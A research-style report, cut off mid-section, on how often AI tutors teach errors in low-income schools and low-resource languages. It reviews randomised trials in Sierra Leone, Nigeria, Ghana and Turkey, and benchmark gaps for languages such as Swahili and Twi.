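# Reliability of AI tutors in low-resource languages and low-income settings

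## What AI tutors are and how they can teach errors

An AI tutor is a program built on a language model that explains, asks questions and gives feedback to a learner in conversation. Companies and charities are trying them in countries where teachers are scarce, including Sierra Leone, Ghana, Nigeria and India. *How is AI Disrupting Teachers’ Roles in Low- and Middle-Income Countries?* (Adam and Lester, 2026), a brief for the research partnership EdTech Hub, describes crowded classrooms where teachers have no time for one-to-one help and some have limited command of their subject. A tutor that can answer every learner at once could provide some of that help. But because teachers are scarce, few people are available to correct the tutor's mistakes.

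### How a tutor produces a reply

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. It computes a probability for every possible next token based on the conversation so far, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats until the reply is complete. Further training makes the replies more helpful and more often right, and some developers add a calculator or a search tool. The basic process does not check sentences against the facts, so a false explanation can be as fluent as a true one.

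An AI tutor gives its underlying model instructions and material that the learner never sees. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) includes the full prompt for a maths tutor tested in UK secondary schools. For each session, the software combined the quiz question, the pupil's wrong answer, an explanation of the misconception behind it, the worked solution, and the pupil's year group and predicted score. It added instructions to keep messages short, ask one question at a time and not give the answer. LearnLM, a Google model tuned for teaching, then drafted each message, and a human tutor approved or changed it before the pupil saw it.

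Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school pupils in Turkey. One group practised with an ordinary chatbot and another with a tutor version that used teachers' input and gave hints. According to the broadcaster KQED, the ordinary version solved the problems correctly only half the time, while the tutor version, which was given the correct solutions, made few errors. These results are for GPT-4, a model from 2023, and current models do far better at school maths. Storing the solution still helps, though, because the model then has to compare two answers rather than solve the problem.

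Some tutors also store the lessons. Rori, a maths tutor from the school network Rising Academies, leads pupils through more than 500 short lessons, and a pupil who struggles gets a hint and then a worked solution. Language models interpret what the pupil types and handle more open conversation. A person can check a stored lesson once, before any pupils see it, but nobody reads a newly generated explanation before the pupil does.

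### Phones, shared tablets and voice

Rori runs on WhatsApp because more people have phones than computers. Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues (2024) report in *Effective and Scalable Math Support* that fewer than 20 per cent of West Africans have a home computer and a solid internet connection, while about 90 per cent have a mobile phone and 3G coverage. In their study in Ghana, pupils worked on their own on a phone for two half-hour sessions a week, with teachers present to fix technical problems. FoondaMate, a study aid on WhatsApp and Messenger, reaches more than a million students on cheap handsets, according to the consultancy Africa Practice. Tutors that use SMS can reach phones without an internet connection, but the messages have to be very short.

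Schools with more equipment use tablets or a computer room. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial in 12 junior secondary schools in Sierra Leone, where two pupils shared each tablet or desktop computer. One typed while the other took notes and helped with the thinking, and they swapped roles each lesson. The teacher introduced the topic, wrote the opening prompts and led a class discussion afterwards. Each school also had a field monitor who charged the devices and dealt with faults. An ordinary school would have to find this help itself.

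Voice suits learners who read poorly. Shashidhara, Chi and colleagues (2026) tested a voice tutor on tablets in four low-fee schools in Delhi (*Voice-Based Chatbots for English Speaking Practice in Multilingual Low-Resource Indian Schools*). The pupil holds down a button and speaks. One program turns the speech into text, a small model (GPT-4o-mini) writes a reply, a filter screens it, and another program reads it aloud. A tutor on an ordinary voice call needs much the same steps. Speech recognition does worse with children, unfamiliar accents and sentences that mix languages, so a voice tutor can mishear a question and correctly answer a different one. The Delhi tutor kept a transcript on the screen, but a call leaves no text for the learner to reread or show to a teacher.

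### Three language cases

A low-resource language has little digital text or recorded speech to train models on, even if many people speak it. Bambara, which millions of people speak in Mali, is an example. The language of instruction is the language a school uses for teaching and exams, and learners often speak a different one at home. Poverty, home language and language of instruction are easy to confuse, and a buyer needs different evidence for each of the following cases.

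The Sierra Leone trial mostly fits the case of a poor school that teaches in English. In such a school, the model writes in English, the language for which it has the most training text, and the main weakness is the learner's English. Eleven teachers in Google's focus groups named reading and writing as an obstacle.

Some pupils have lessons and examinations in English but use a tutor that explains in their home language. One Sierra Leonean teacher saw Gemini offer to switch to Krio, the country's common language, and then teach the laws of indices in it. The pupil may follow more of the explanation, but the model has less text to draw on in that language, and the pupil still has to connect the explanation with the English terms in the examination. A school's official language can differ from the one its teachers use to explain. Shashidhara and colleagues found that the Delhi schools, though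 officially English-medium, used English textbooks but taught mainly in Hindi.

In a school that teaches wholly in a low-resource language, an AI tutor's exercises, explanations, marking and stored solutions all have to be sound in that language. Adam and Lester recount that when the Malian organisation RobotsMali asked ChatGPT for children's stories in Bambara, the text was "nonsensical and unreadable". That attempt dates from 2024 or earlier and concerned stories, so it does not measure what current models can do in a Bambara maths lesson. A good result from an English-medium school does not measure this either.

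### Types of tutor error

This report defines a tutor error broadly, as a tutor message that is factually wrong, marks an answer wrongly, misdiagnoses a mistake, or is worded so badly that it misleads. *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) similarly requires a sound reply to be correct, identify the pupil's real mistake, avoid confusing wording, and not invent errors in a correct solution. Several examples below come from *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch, 2025), which checked GPT-4's feedback on a statistics mock exam at the University of Munich.

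| Type | Classroom example | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact | The tutor explains ordered categories (small, medium, large) as if they had no order. | Herklotz and colleagues |
| Wrong method | The tutor shows one formula for a statistic and explains the steps of another. | Herklotz and colleagues |
| Right answer marked wrong | Students answer 0.3021 euro; the tutor rejects it because the stored solution reads "30 cents". | Herklotz and colleagues |
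| Wrong answer praised | A pupil writes 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5; the tutor replies "Great work" and moves on. | Invented |
| Wrong diagnosis | A pupil miscopies a minus sign; the tutor reteaches negative numbers from the beginning. | Invented |
| Misread question | A pupil picks option D, "Impossible"; the tutor's draft treats D as "Certain". | The LearnLM Team |
| Misleading wording | The tutor writes "Exactly!" and pupils have to ask their teacher what it means. | Google |
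| Content outside the curriculum | In a lesson on whole numbers, the tutor brings in angles. | Google |

A tutor can endorse a wrong answer much less openly than in the fractions example. *EduFair-Bench* (2026), a test of tutors' fairness, counts a mistake as missed when the tutor ignores it, accepts it or builds further reasoning on it. It also counts a general request to go through the steps again as a miss, because the request does not point to the error. An auditor who looks only for false statements would not flag such a request.

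When models misdiagnose a pupil's difficulty, they seem to err towards finding a gap in understanding. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) found this tendency when it compared models' labels for pupils' difficulties in maths dialogues with those of human judges. The models labelled 61 per cent of procedural slips as gaps in understanding, though the test contained only six slips. Because the models shared this bias, asking a second model to confirm the first one's diagnosis would give false reassurance.

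Content from outside the curriculum is often true. It counts as a tutor error only when it misleads, for instance by teaching a method that the examiner will not accept. Otherwise it just uses up lesson time.

How broadly an evaluator defines an error affects the error rate. Herklotz and colleagues flagged anything that might confuse a first-term student and found errors in 167 of 2,389 pieces of feedback, about 7 per cent, even though GPT-4 had the instructors' solutions. The LearnLM Team reported five factual errors in 3,617 drafts, or 0.1 per cent. The newer model and the simpler maths probably explain much of the difference. But the LearnLM figure comes from a review of messages that human tutors had changed, so it would miss any error the tutors approved without changes. It also excludes most of the edits made for factual or contextual clarity, a category that accounted for a third of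 all 926 edits.

### From tutor error to taught error

A taught error is a tutor error that a learner accepts and later repeats without the tutor. For example, a pupil adds two fractions by adding the tops and the bottoms, and writes 2/5. The tutor praises the answer. This fits what she already believed, so she doesn't notice the error and takes her method to be a rule. Her partner copies the answer while the teacher is busy at another table. In a test two weeks later, the pupil uses the same method again.

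A rough formula for the number of taught errors follows from those steps:

T = N × e × (1 − d) × (1 − c) × r

N is the number of tutor messages that learners read, and e is the share that contain a tutor error. The detection rate d is the share of tutor errors that learners notice. Of the errors they miss, c is the share that somebody else corrects, and r is the share of the remainder that learners later repeat. Suppose 10,000 messages contain 100 errors. If learners notice 15, others correct a tenth of the rest, and learners repeat half of what remains, the tutor has taught about 38 errors. If learners instead notice 60 and others correct half of the rest, with learners still repeating half of what remains, the number of taught errors falls to 10. The formula makes the tutor look slightly more reliable than it is, since a learner who notices an error may still not know the correct answer.

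The invented figure of 15 in 100 is in line with an experiment by Tiffany Li's team, in which learners reported about 15 per cent of planted errors even though they had an online textbook and a search engine, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025). Some checked an answer only when it clashed with what they already knew, which gives a beginner little protection. Li, Song and colleagues (2026) note in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* that most public chatbots give confident, eloquent answers by default even when they are wrong, so the tutor's tone does not help learners either. Herklotz and colleagues distinguish errors that students can spot and dismiss, such as the quarrel over 30 cents, from "silent" errors that explain a concept wrongly in convincing prose. Silent errors are more likely to become taught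 errors.

Pupils who read poorly find it even harder to notice a tutor's errors. Teachers in the Sierra Leone trial told Google that long replies were too hard for weak readers, and that some pupils miscopied the question from the board, so the conversation started from the wrong problem. Several teachers paired pupils at one screen so that the stronger one might catch what the other missed.

Teachers are the next check on errors, but large classes make checking harder. One teacher in the trial described pupils calling for help from every side at once. Five teachers said that different devices showed different content, so a correction at the blackboard may apply to only one pair's screen. Twelve teachers also spoke of using Gemini to add to their own knowledge. That may be a benefit, but a teacher who learned a topic from the same model is no longer an independent check on it and could pass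 an error on to a whole class.

Books and the internet could settle a doubt where they are available, but one teacher described borrowing a textbook from a colleague who soon wanted it back, and nine reported trouble with the internet connection or the power. Marked homework and tests are the last check, but Adam and Lester list timely feedback among the things that overstretched teachers struggle to give. These weaknesses tend to occur together, so in a school with few books, the teacher is also likely to have no time to look at the screen.

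Builders can stop errors before learners see them through deferral, in which the tutor chooses to withhold its own answer and pass the question to a checked source, a program or a person. Errors that get through need an audit, in which people who did not build the tutor carry out a planned check of its real conversations and of what learners took from them.

### How to read an effect size

Researchers express learning gains in standard deviations (SD), a unit equal to the typical spread of scores among learners. Google equates the 0.258 SD gain in Sierra Leone with a pupil rising from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. That figure is an intention-to-treat effect, which compares everyone assigned to the tutor with everyone assigned to ordinary lessons, however much they used the tutor. A treatment-on-the-treated effect (0.380 SD for completing the planned twelve hours) estimates the gain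 from actual use. Both are averages over a whole test, so a class can show a substantial gain even if some pupils learn a false rule about fractions.

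## What field trials in developing countries have measured

The main field trials of AI tutors in developing countries took place in Sierra Leone, Nigeria, Ghana and Turkey. In each, researchers chose at random which pupils used a tutor, then compared their later test scores with those of the other pupils. In Sierra Leone, Nigeria and Ghana, pupils with the tutor gained between 0.26 and 0.36 standard deviations more than those without it. In Turkey, pupils who practised with an ordinary chatbot did worse in the exam than pupils who practised without AI. No trial measured how many errors its tutor taught.

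### Gemini in maths lessons in Sierra Leone

The Sierra Leone trial ran from October to December 2025 in 12 government-supported schools in Port Loko District, with pupils aged 13 or older in grades 7 and 8. Google worked with Fab AI, an education-technology organisation that led the evaluation. They randomly assigned half of the maths classes in each school and grade (24 of 48 in total) to use Gemini's Guided Learning mode, which leads pupils towards an answer with questions. These classes used Gemini in two of their four weekly maths lessons, for a planned total of 12 hours over eight weeks, while the other classes had only ordinary lessons. Pupils used Gemini 2.5 Pro until Google updated the app, then Gemini 3.0 Pro for the last three weeks. Cheap tutors often run on smaller models, so they may not match this result.

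Teachers had a day of training, and they planned and led each lesson. The result therefore applies to Gemini used with a prepared teacher, a partner at the same screen and a field monitor in every school, not to a pupil using it alone on a phone.

Oxford MeasurEd, a research consultancy, wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which pupils had used Gemini. Pupils in the Gemini classes scored 0.258 SD higher, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.027 to 0.488. This means that true effects from almost nothing to about half an SD fit the data reasonably well.

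The 0.258 figure is adjusted for pupils' scores before the trial. Without that adjustment, the estimate is 0.216 SD, and its interval (about −0.05 to 0.48) includes zero. The Gemini classes happened to start slightly behind in maths, so a plain comparison of final scores understates their progress. Adjusting for earlier scores is normal practice and gives a more precise estimate, but the evidence would be stronger if both intervals excluded zero. The headline figure of 1,763 pupils includes everyone who took at least one test, but the unadjusted estimate uses only the 1,637 who took the final test, and the adjusted estimate uses only the 1,423 who took both.

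Extra maths time may explain part of the gain. Some classes used Gemini for more than 24 hours, which is double the planned 12 hours and equal to eight weeks of four 45-minute lessons. Those classes must have either added lessons or continued into the trial's ninth week with Gemini in nearly every lesson. Many teachers taught both kinds of class, and two described sharing methods with colleagues across the two groups, which would have made the gain look smaller. So would the extra lessons that one teacher ran to help an ordinary class keep up.

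#### Which pupils gained

The average gain combines very different results from the two grades. In grade 8, pupils with Gemini gained about 0.35 SD more than pupils in ordinary lessons. In grade 7, they did slightly worse, by 0.078 SD. Google marks the grade 7 result as statistically significant, but it rests on only 16 classes, and with so few classes the usual methods tend to understate the uncertainty. It is safer to read it as no gain than as harm. The cause of the difference between grades is unclear, since both study the same topics at different depths and took the same tests.

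Pupils who were already good at maths benefited more. The effect grew by 0.195 SD for each additional SD in a pupil's starting score. By that estimate, Gemini raised scores by about 0.45 SD for a pupil who started one SD above the average, but by only about 0.05 SD for a pupil who started one SD below it. Weaker pupils are also likely to have the most trouble noticing a tutor's errors.

In focus groups after the trial, teachers complained that pupils read poorly and that the tutor's replies were too long, and two asked for audio. Yet Google found no sign that pupils with low reading scores gained less. Pupils worked in pairs, so weak readers may have relied on their partners to read the screen. If so, the result would not apply to a tutor that each pupil uses alone.

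One teacher also recalled that it was hard to guide the whole class at once because pupils' screens showed different questions. The teacher who saw Gemini switch to Krio took a screenshot and called the field monitor over. It is unclear from the account whether the explanation in Krio was correct, and this account is the trial's only evidence on a low-resource language.

### Extra sessions in Nigeria and Ghana

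Pupils in the Nigerian and Ghanaian trials used the tutor in addition to their ordinary lessons, so the extra study time alone could have raised their scores.

#### Copilot after school in Nigeria

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025), a World Bank paper, reports a trial of Microsoft Copilot, then running on GPT-4, as an English tutor in nine public schools in Benin City. About half of the eligible pupils, who were typically 15 years old, volunteered, and a lottery chose who could attend. The winners had up to twelve 90-minute sessions after school over six weeks in June and July 2024. They worked in pairs at a computer, starting from a prompt that the teacher supplied. Teachers kept pupils on task but did not teach the topic themselves, and in the first session they warned pupils that the chatbot could invent facts. The programme offered no extra sessions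 to pupils who lost the lottery, but some of them attended the tutoring anyway, mainly in the first weeks, because some teachers did not keep them out. This would have made the measured gain smaller.

The headline gain of 0.31 SD comes from a test that combined English with questions about AI and digital skills. Pupils who had spent six weeks using a chatbot had an obvious advantage on the AI questions, where the gain was also 0.31 SD. For English alone, the main outcome, the gain was about 0.24 SD (the paper's summary rounds it down to 0.23). Lottery winners also scored 0.21 SD higher in the schools' own end-of-term English exam. This may be the most useful result for a buyer, because the schools ran the exam independently and it covered much more than the tutoring sessions.

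Only 422 of the 657 pupils whom the lottery assigned to the tutor completed the final test, as did 337 of the 671 in the comparison group, a loss of 36 and 50 per cent. If the missing pupils differed between the groups, for instance because less motivated pupils who lost the lottery stayed away, the comparison is no longer fully random. De Simone and colleagues recalculated the English gain under different assumptions about the missing pupils and got estimates between 0.19 and 0.24 SD. The gain in the school exam fell to 0.13 SD in one of these calculations.

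The result also depends heavily on one school, Idia College. Without it, the combined gain drops from 0.31 to 0.156 SD, with an interval of roughly −0.01 to 0.32, while leaving out any other school changes the result very little. Idia College has about a third of the pupils, so excluding it makes the estimate less precise, but that alone would not be expected to halve the estimate. The gains also appeared larger for girls, for pupils with better earlier marks and for those from better-off homes. De Simone and colleagues advise caution about the result for girls, because one girls-only school that started behind the others seems to have influenced it.

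#### Rori in Ghana

Henkel and colleagues randomly assigned five of Rising Academies' schools in Ghana to use Rori, the WhatsApp maths tutor, and six to continue without it. The trial lasted from February to August 2023. Pupils with Rori used it for an hour a week in study periods. Both groups had the same maths lessons and took the same 35-question test at the beginning and end of the trial. Pupils with Rori improved by 5.13 marks and the others by 2.12.

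Dividing the difference of 3.01 marks by the typical spread of scores, about 8.2 marks, gives 0.366 SD, which is probably why some accounts of the trial give 0.36 and others 0.37. The reported number of pupils varies much more, from about 1,000 in an early version of the paper to about 500 in the later one. The smaller number is close to the 477 pupils who took both tests and whose scores were used to calculate the effect size. The larger one seems to count everyone the study was meant to reach in the 11 schools, since only 637 pupils took even the first test. Rori's *Learning Outcomes* page still puts the 1,000 pupils next to the 0.36 effect, which makes the sample behind that effect look twice as large as it is.

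A quarter of the pupils who took the first test missed the second, and on average they had scored lower on the first test than the pupils who took both. The paper gives inconsistent first-test averages for the pupils who took both, 22.3 marks in one place and about 20.2 in another.

The statistics have a more serious weakness. Henkel and colleagues assigned whole schools to Rori but analysed the scores as though they had assigned each pupil separately. Pupils at one school share teachers and conditions, so their scores tend to be similar, and 477 pupils in 11 schools provide less information than 477 unrelated pupils would. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of pupils by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the average number of pupils per school and ρ measures how similar pupils in the same school are. AEA RCT Registry's *AI, implementation and academic outcomes in poor resource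 settings* (2024), an entry for a follow-up study, gives ρ as 0.09 in the 2023 data. With 43 pupils per school, the divisor is about 4.8, so the 477 pupils count for roughly 100. The confidence interval then stretches from about zero to 0.7 SD. This is an approximation, because the 0.09 figure comes from starting scores, and gains may cluster less or more than those scores do. Even so, the result is much less certain than the published p < 0.001 suggests.

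The follow-up was a pilot planned for February to May 2025, with about 2,531 pupils in 17 schools. It added government schools and other low-cost private schools, partly because staff had closely monitored the first trial and other schools might not use Rori as faithfully. The planners calculated that the pilot could reliably detect only an effect of 0.488 SD or more, so it could easily miss one of 0.36 SD. The registry entry lists no results. J-PAL's *Scaling AI-Powered Math Tutoring Across Diverse Educational Contexts*, a summary from a research network that runs randomised trials, describes the next step as a trial with 45 schools and about 8,100 pupils. It states that the pilot showed the approach is feasible, but gives no estimate of its effect on learning. The 2023 trial therefore remains the only published estimate of Rori's effect.

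#### Years of schooling and longer trials

The researchers in all three countries also converted their results into years of schooling, but these figures are not comparable. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) equates Google's 0.258 SD with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. De Simone and colleagues equate 0.31 SD with two years, while Henkel and colleagues equate 0.36 SD, the largest effect, with only about one. The conversion depends on how much the researchers think pupils normally learn in a year, and where that is very little, a moderate gain looks like years of progress. SDs are the better unit for comparing the trials, though they depend on the test used.

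These gains may not keep growing with time. De Simone and colleagues project a gain of 1.2 to 2.2 SD from a full school year of Copilot sessions, assuming each extra session adds as much as the last. A recent trial in a rich country found much smaller gains. *One Click Away* (2026) reports on two years of Khan Academy's AI tutor, Khanmigo, in existing remedial maths sessions at 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Being assigned to it raised scores by about 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year, and a full year of active use raised them by an estimated 0.14 SD. Pupils in Benin City may have more to gain than pupils in Tennessee, but a buyer should look for a year-long result from a similar school before budgeting for a gain near 1 SD.

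### How much of Rori's teaching was written in advance

In the Ghana trial, which is often cited as evidence for tutoring by language models, the maths teaching seems to have been almost entirely written in advance. The explanations, questions, hints and worked solutions came from Rori's stored lessons. Henkel and colleagues credit language models with open conversations about a pupil's goals and ways of studying. No source gives the percentage of what pupils read that came from a model.

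The history of Rori's generated chat supports this reading. *Safe Generative Chats in a WhatsApp Intelligent Tutoring System* (Levonian and Henkel, 2024) describes a GPT-3.5-generated conversation that Rising Academies tested in classrooms in December 2023 and released in February 2024, months after the trial had ended. The conversation encouraged pupils to believe that ability grows with practice, then sent them to the ordinary maths exercises. Rori now uses Anthropic's Claude models, and Anthropic describes it as a mix of prepared lesson plans and generated conversations.

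Rori's 0.36 SD effect in Ghana is therefore mainly evidence for extra practice with checked lessons delivered by chat. It doesn't show whether a tutor that generates its explanations during the chat would do better or worse. For someone choosing between the two designs, the result is a point in favour of stored lessons.

A tutor with prepared lessons can still mark answers wrongly. For *Learning to Love LLMs for Answer Interpretation*, Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues (2025) collected 53,000 open answers from Rori pupils in several African countries. A program with fixed rules had trouble marking about 1 per cent of them correctly, and the researchers tested language models on those answers. At that rate, a pupil who answers hundreds of questions would probably meet a few such errors. The figure comes from a separate dataset, so it does not measure how often Rori mismarked answers during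 the trial.

### Practice and exam results in Turkey

The Turkish experiment, by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, shows why good results during practice are not enough. In each of four maths sessions, a teacher reviewed the topic, and then some classes practised with the ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some with the tutor version, and some with only their books and notes. All pupils then sat an exam without help.

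According to KQED, pupils with the ordinary chatbot solved 48 per cent more practice problems correctly than pupils without AI, but scored 17 per cent lower in the exam. Pupils with the tutor version solved 127 per cent more practice problems correctly and did about as well in the exam as those without AI. Either version would have looked effective if a company had reported only how well pupils did while using it.

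One explanation is that pupils copied the ordinary chatbot's answers without learning the method. De Simone and colleagues interpret the result this way, and use it to argue for prompts that make the model behave as a tutor. The chatbot's errors may also have contributed, because a pupil who studied its steps carefully could have learned a wrong method. It solved the problems correctly only about half the time, and KQED reported that its method was wrong in 42 per cent of cases and its arithmetic in 8 per cent.

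The experiment cannot easily separate these explanations because the tutor version both gave hints instead of answers and had the correct solutions. Testing the two changes separately would require a third chatbot that gave full answers from a checked solution. Current models would make far fewer mistakes on the same problems, which makes the second explanation much weaker for maths in a major language but doesn't affect the first. Pupils also misjudged their own learning, as KQED reported that those with the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less.

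### What the trials left unmeasured

None of the four trials counted the errors the chatbot taught pupils, and only the Turkish trial has a published figure for how often the chatbot was wrong. The lack of a count is most striking in Sierra Leone, because Google recorded all the conversations there. Google used a small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, to sort 113,344 messages from pupils and Gemini. Of these messages, 97.4 per cent came from conversations about the curriculum, and 91.4 per cent came from conversations in which pupils were trying to build skill or understanding. Gemini asked a guiding question in 76.4 per cent of its own messages and gave a direct solution in 2.1 per cent.

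These figures describe what the conversations were about and how Gemini taught, but not whether it was right. Even a guiding question can be an error, for example if Gemini accepts a pupil's wrong answer and asks for the next step. If half of the messages came from Gemini, an error rate of 0.1 per cent, the figure from the LearnLM trial in the UK, would mean about 57 errors. The 7 per cent rate that Herklotz and colleagues found, using a stricter definition and an older model, would mean almost 4,000. The lower rate is more plausible for a recent model teaching school maths in English, but Google's published figures are compatible with either.

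Google also could not check whether pupils who saw an error did worse afterwards. Pupils shared devices, and different pairs used the same tablet in different lessons, so Google could not match a conversation to a pupil's test score. A log of who used each device in each lesson would have helped match conversations at least to pairs.

In Nigeria, De Simone and colleagues warned teachers and pupils about false answers but did not count the errors. They recommend that later studies look more closely at the conversations. The paper on the Ghana trial has no error count either. Levonian and Henkel studied 126,278 messages from more than 8,000 conversations in Rori's later chat, but they were looking for harmful or inappropriate content, and their safety filter would not have flagged a wrong formula.

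The UK trial came closer to combining the two kinds of evidence. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* counted factual errors in LearnLM's drafts and measured how 165 pupils did on new problems from later topics. Pupils who had chatted with LearnLM solved 66.2 per cent of these problems, compared with 60.7 per cent for pupils who had only a human tutor. But human tutors checked every message before it reached a pupil, a protection that most low-income schools lack. The trial does not provide an error rate for an unsupervised tutor in Freetown or Benin City.

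No trial tested a tutor in a low-resource language. The Nigerian sessions taught English in English, and Rori and Gemini also taught in English, apart from that one lesson in Krio. Turkish has plenty of digital text, so the Turkish experiment was not such a test either. A ministry that wants a tutor in Krio, Twi or Edo cannot rely on the gains from these trials, and it would have to test the tutor's accuracy in that language first.

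The trials also tested pupils at the end of the programme and have not reported whether the gains lasted. They therefore don't show how long pupils would retain an error the tutor had taught them. Ordinary lessons might correct it within weeks, or pupils might still make it in the final examination.

### How an average gain can hide taught errors

An average gain combines a tutor's good and bad effects on pupils. For example, if test scores have an SD of 8 marks, practice with the tutor might raise every pupil's score by 3 marks, while the tutor also teaches one pupil in five a false rule about fractions that lowers their scores by 5 marks. The average gain would be 3 − (0.2 × 5) = 2 marks, or 0.25 SD. That is close to the result in Sierra Leone, but a fifth of the pupils would have scored 2 marks higher without the tutor.

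An AI tutor that praises wrong answers may harm pupils without lowering their test scores. A pupil who doesn't know how to add 1/2 and 1/3 guesses and gets no marks. After a tutor has praised the answer 2/5, the same pupil confidently adds the numerators and the denominators and still gets no marks, but now has a wrong method to unlearn as well as a right one to learn. Researchers would have to record which wrong answer each pupil gave to detect this change.

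A broad test also has few questions on any single topic. Google planned to report separate effects for five areas of maths, including algebra and everyday arithmetic, but didn't because the test had too few questions in each area for reliable scores. If Gemini had taught a whole class a false rule about fractions, the error might have affected only one or two questions, and gains on other questions could easily have outweighed it.

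Pupils in a trial's comparison group also learn errors, from teachers, classmates and their own guesses. A tutor that teaches some errors can therefore still be better than the lessons it replaces. For a ministry choosing only between the two, the average gain over the comparison group is the right place to start. That figure is much less useful to a developer or an auditor, who could keep the gain and remove the errors if they knew where the errors were. To find out, they need to read samples of real conversations and then test the pupils on the points the tutor got wrong.

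### The four trials compared

| | Sierra Leone | Nigeria | Ghana | Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date and length | October–December 2025, about 8 weeks | June–July 2024, 6 weeks | February–August 2023 | Four sessions |
| Pupils | 1,763 took at least one test; 1,423 took both | 1,328 entered the lottery; 759 took the final test | 637 took the first test; 477 took both | Nearly 1,000 |
| Assigned at random | Classes | Individual volunteers | Schools | Classes, to one of three kinds of practice |
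| Tutor | Gemini 2.5 Pro, then 3.0 Pro | Microsoft Copilot with GPT-4 | Rori, mostly prepared maths lessons | GPT-4, as a plain chatbot or a tutor with hints and solutions |
| Subject and language | Maths in English, one reported lesson in Krio | English, in English | Maths in English | Maths; no low-resource language |
| Teacher's role | Planned and led the lessons | Gave the first prompt and supervised | Solved technical problems | Reviewed the topic before practice |
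| Comparison group | Ordinary maths lessons | No extra sessions, though some pupils got into the tutoring | Same maths lessons, no Rori in study periods | Practice with books and notes |
| Result | +0.258 SD (0.216 unadjusted); about +0.35 in grade 8 and −0.08 in grade 7 | +0.31 SD combined; about +0.24 in English; +0.21 in the school exam | +0.36 to 0.37 SD | Exam scores 17% lower with the plain chatbot; about the same with the tutor version |
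| Main weaknesses | Wide interval; possible extra maths time; on-site support | Heavy dropout; extra study time; one influential school | Few schools, analysed as separate pupils; extra practice | Very short; old model; hints and solutions introduced together |
| Tutor errors | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted | Plain chatbot right about half the time; taught errors not counted |

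## Why tutors make more errors in some languages, and how large the gaps are

Since the field trials did not test a tutor in a low-resource language, the evidence on accuracy comes mostly from benchmarks, fixed sets of questions that researchers put to many models. The best current models are now nearly as accurate in Hindi, Bengali and Swahili as in English. The gap is still wide for Twi, one of the main languages of Ghana, and much wider on the smaller models that cheap tutors often use. None of the maths or knowledge scores below covers Krio or Bambara.

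### Where the extra errors come from

#### Little text and broken-up words

Developers have far less training text in most languages than in English. English makes up 42.8 per cent of Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages. Hindi makes up 0.20 per cent and Telugu, an Indian language with 96 million speakers, 0.02 per cent (Gupta, Pal Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025, *Multilingual Performance Biases of Large Language Models in Education*). Many African languages also have very little text. *AFRILANGTUTOR* (Belay, Nahin and colleagues, 2026) compares ten of them with English in two collections that developers use for training. One collection has 1.8 billion English documents, and some of the African languages have less than 0.01 per cent of the English total.

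A model's training data may contain the English word "denominator" beside worked fractions many thousands of times, but its Yoruba equivalent hardly at all. When a tutor using that model has to produce the Yoruba word, the model may assign several candidates almost equal probability, and it can easily pick a wrong one.

The way models split text adds to the problem. A program called a tokeniser first cuts each message into tokens from a fixed list. Developers build that list from the most common letter sequences in their training text, so a common English word is usually one token, while a word in a low-resource language may become four or five. The Swahili word *aliwagawia* ("she shared it out among them") combines a subject, a tense, an object and a verb. The tokeniser may cut the word in the middle of those parts, which makes it harder for the model to work out who shared with whom. Gupta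 and colleagues cite a study of 137 languages that linked differences in performance to tokenisation. Extra tokens also make each reply slower and, because providers usually charge by the token, more expensive.

#### Reasoning through English

Many models reason in English even when the question and the reply are in another language. Developers often encourage this because it makes the answers more accurate. *Show Your Work in Swahili* (Lundin, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research in which instructing models to reason in the user's language made the reasoning easier to read but lowered accuracy. In another experiment it describes, training a small model (Qwen2.5-7B) to stay in the language of the question cut its score on Swahili maths problems from 14.0 per cent to between 2.1 and 3.7 per cent.

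Reasoning in English means that meaning has to cross between languages twice, and it can change each time. Suppose a Swahili-speaking pupil asks: "A bus leaves at *saa mbili asubuhi* and the journey takes three hours. When does it arrive?" The phrase literally means "hour two of the morning". But Swahili speakers count the hours of the day from about six in the morning, so the bus leaves at 8 am and arrives at 11 am, which is *saa tano*, "hour five". This invented problem can go four ways:

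| Tutor's reading of *saa mbili* | Sum in English | Tutor's reply in Swahili | Time the pupil understands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 am (correct) | 8 + 3 = 11 am | *saa tano*, "hour five" | 11 am |
| 8 am (correct) | 8 + 3 = 11 am | *saa kumi na moja*, "hour eleven" | 5 am |
| 2 am (too literal) | 2 + 3 = 5 am | *saa kumi na moja*, "hour eleven" | 5 am |
| 2 am (too literal) | 2 + 3 = 5 am | *saa tano*, "hour five" | 11 am |

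The tutor adds correctly every time. When it understands the question but translates "11" word for word, it tells the pupil that the bus arrived three hours before it left, and a developer who reads the English reasoning will find no error there. When the tutor is too literal in both directions, the mistakes cancel out, and a test that checks only final answers marks the reply correct. The risk remains even with a stored solution, because if that solution contains "11", the tutor may reject a pupil's correct answer of *saa tano*.

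A leading model can probably explain how Swahili speakers tell the time, but it is more likely to make mistakes about a local measure of grain or land that rarely appears online.

School material translated in advance also needs checking. Lundin and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to translate 7,473 English maths problems and their solutions into Swahili, then kept only the 2,308 that scored well on an automatic measure of translation quality. The other 69 per cent were not necessarily wrong, because the researchers chose a strict threshold and human translations of similar problems often scored no higher. But a developer who translates a whole question bank by machine should expect that somebody will need to read many of the items.

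#### School words, dialects and mixed sentences

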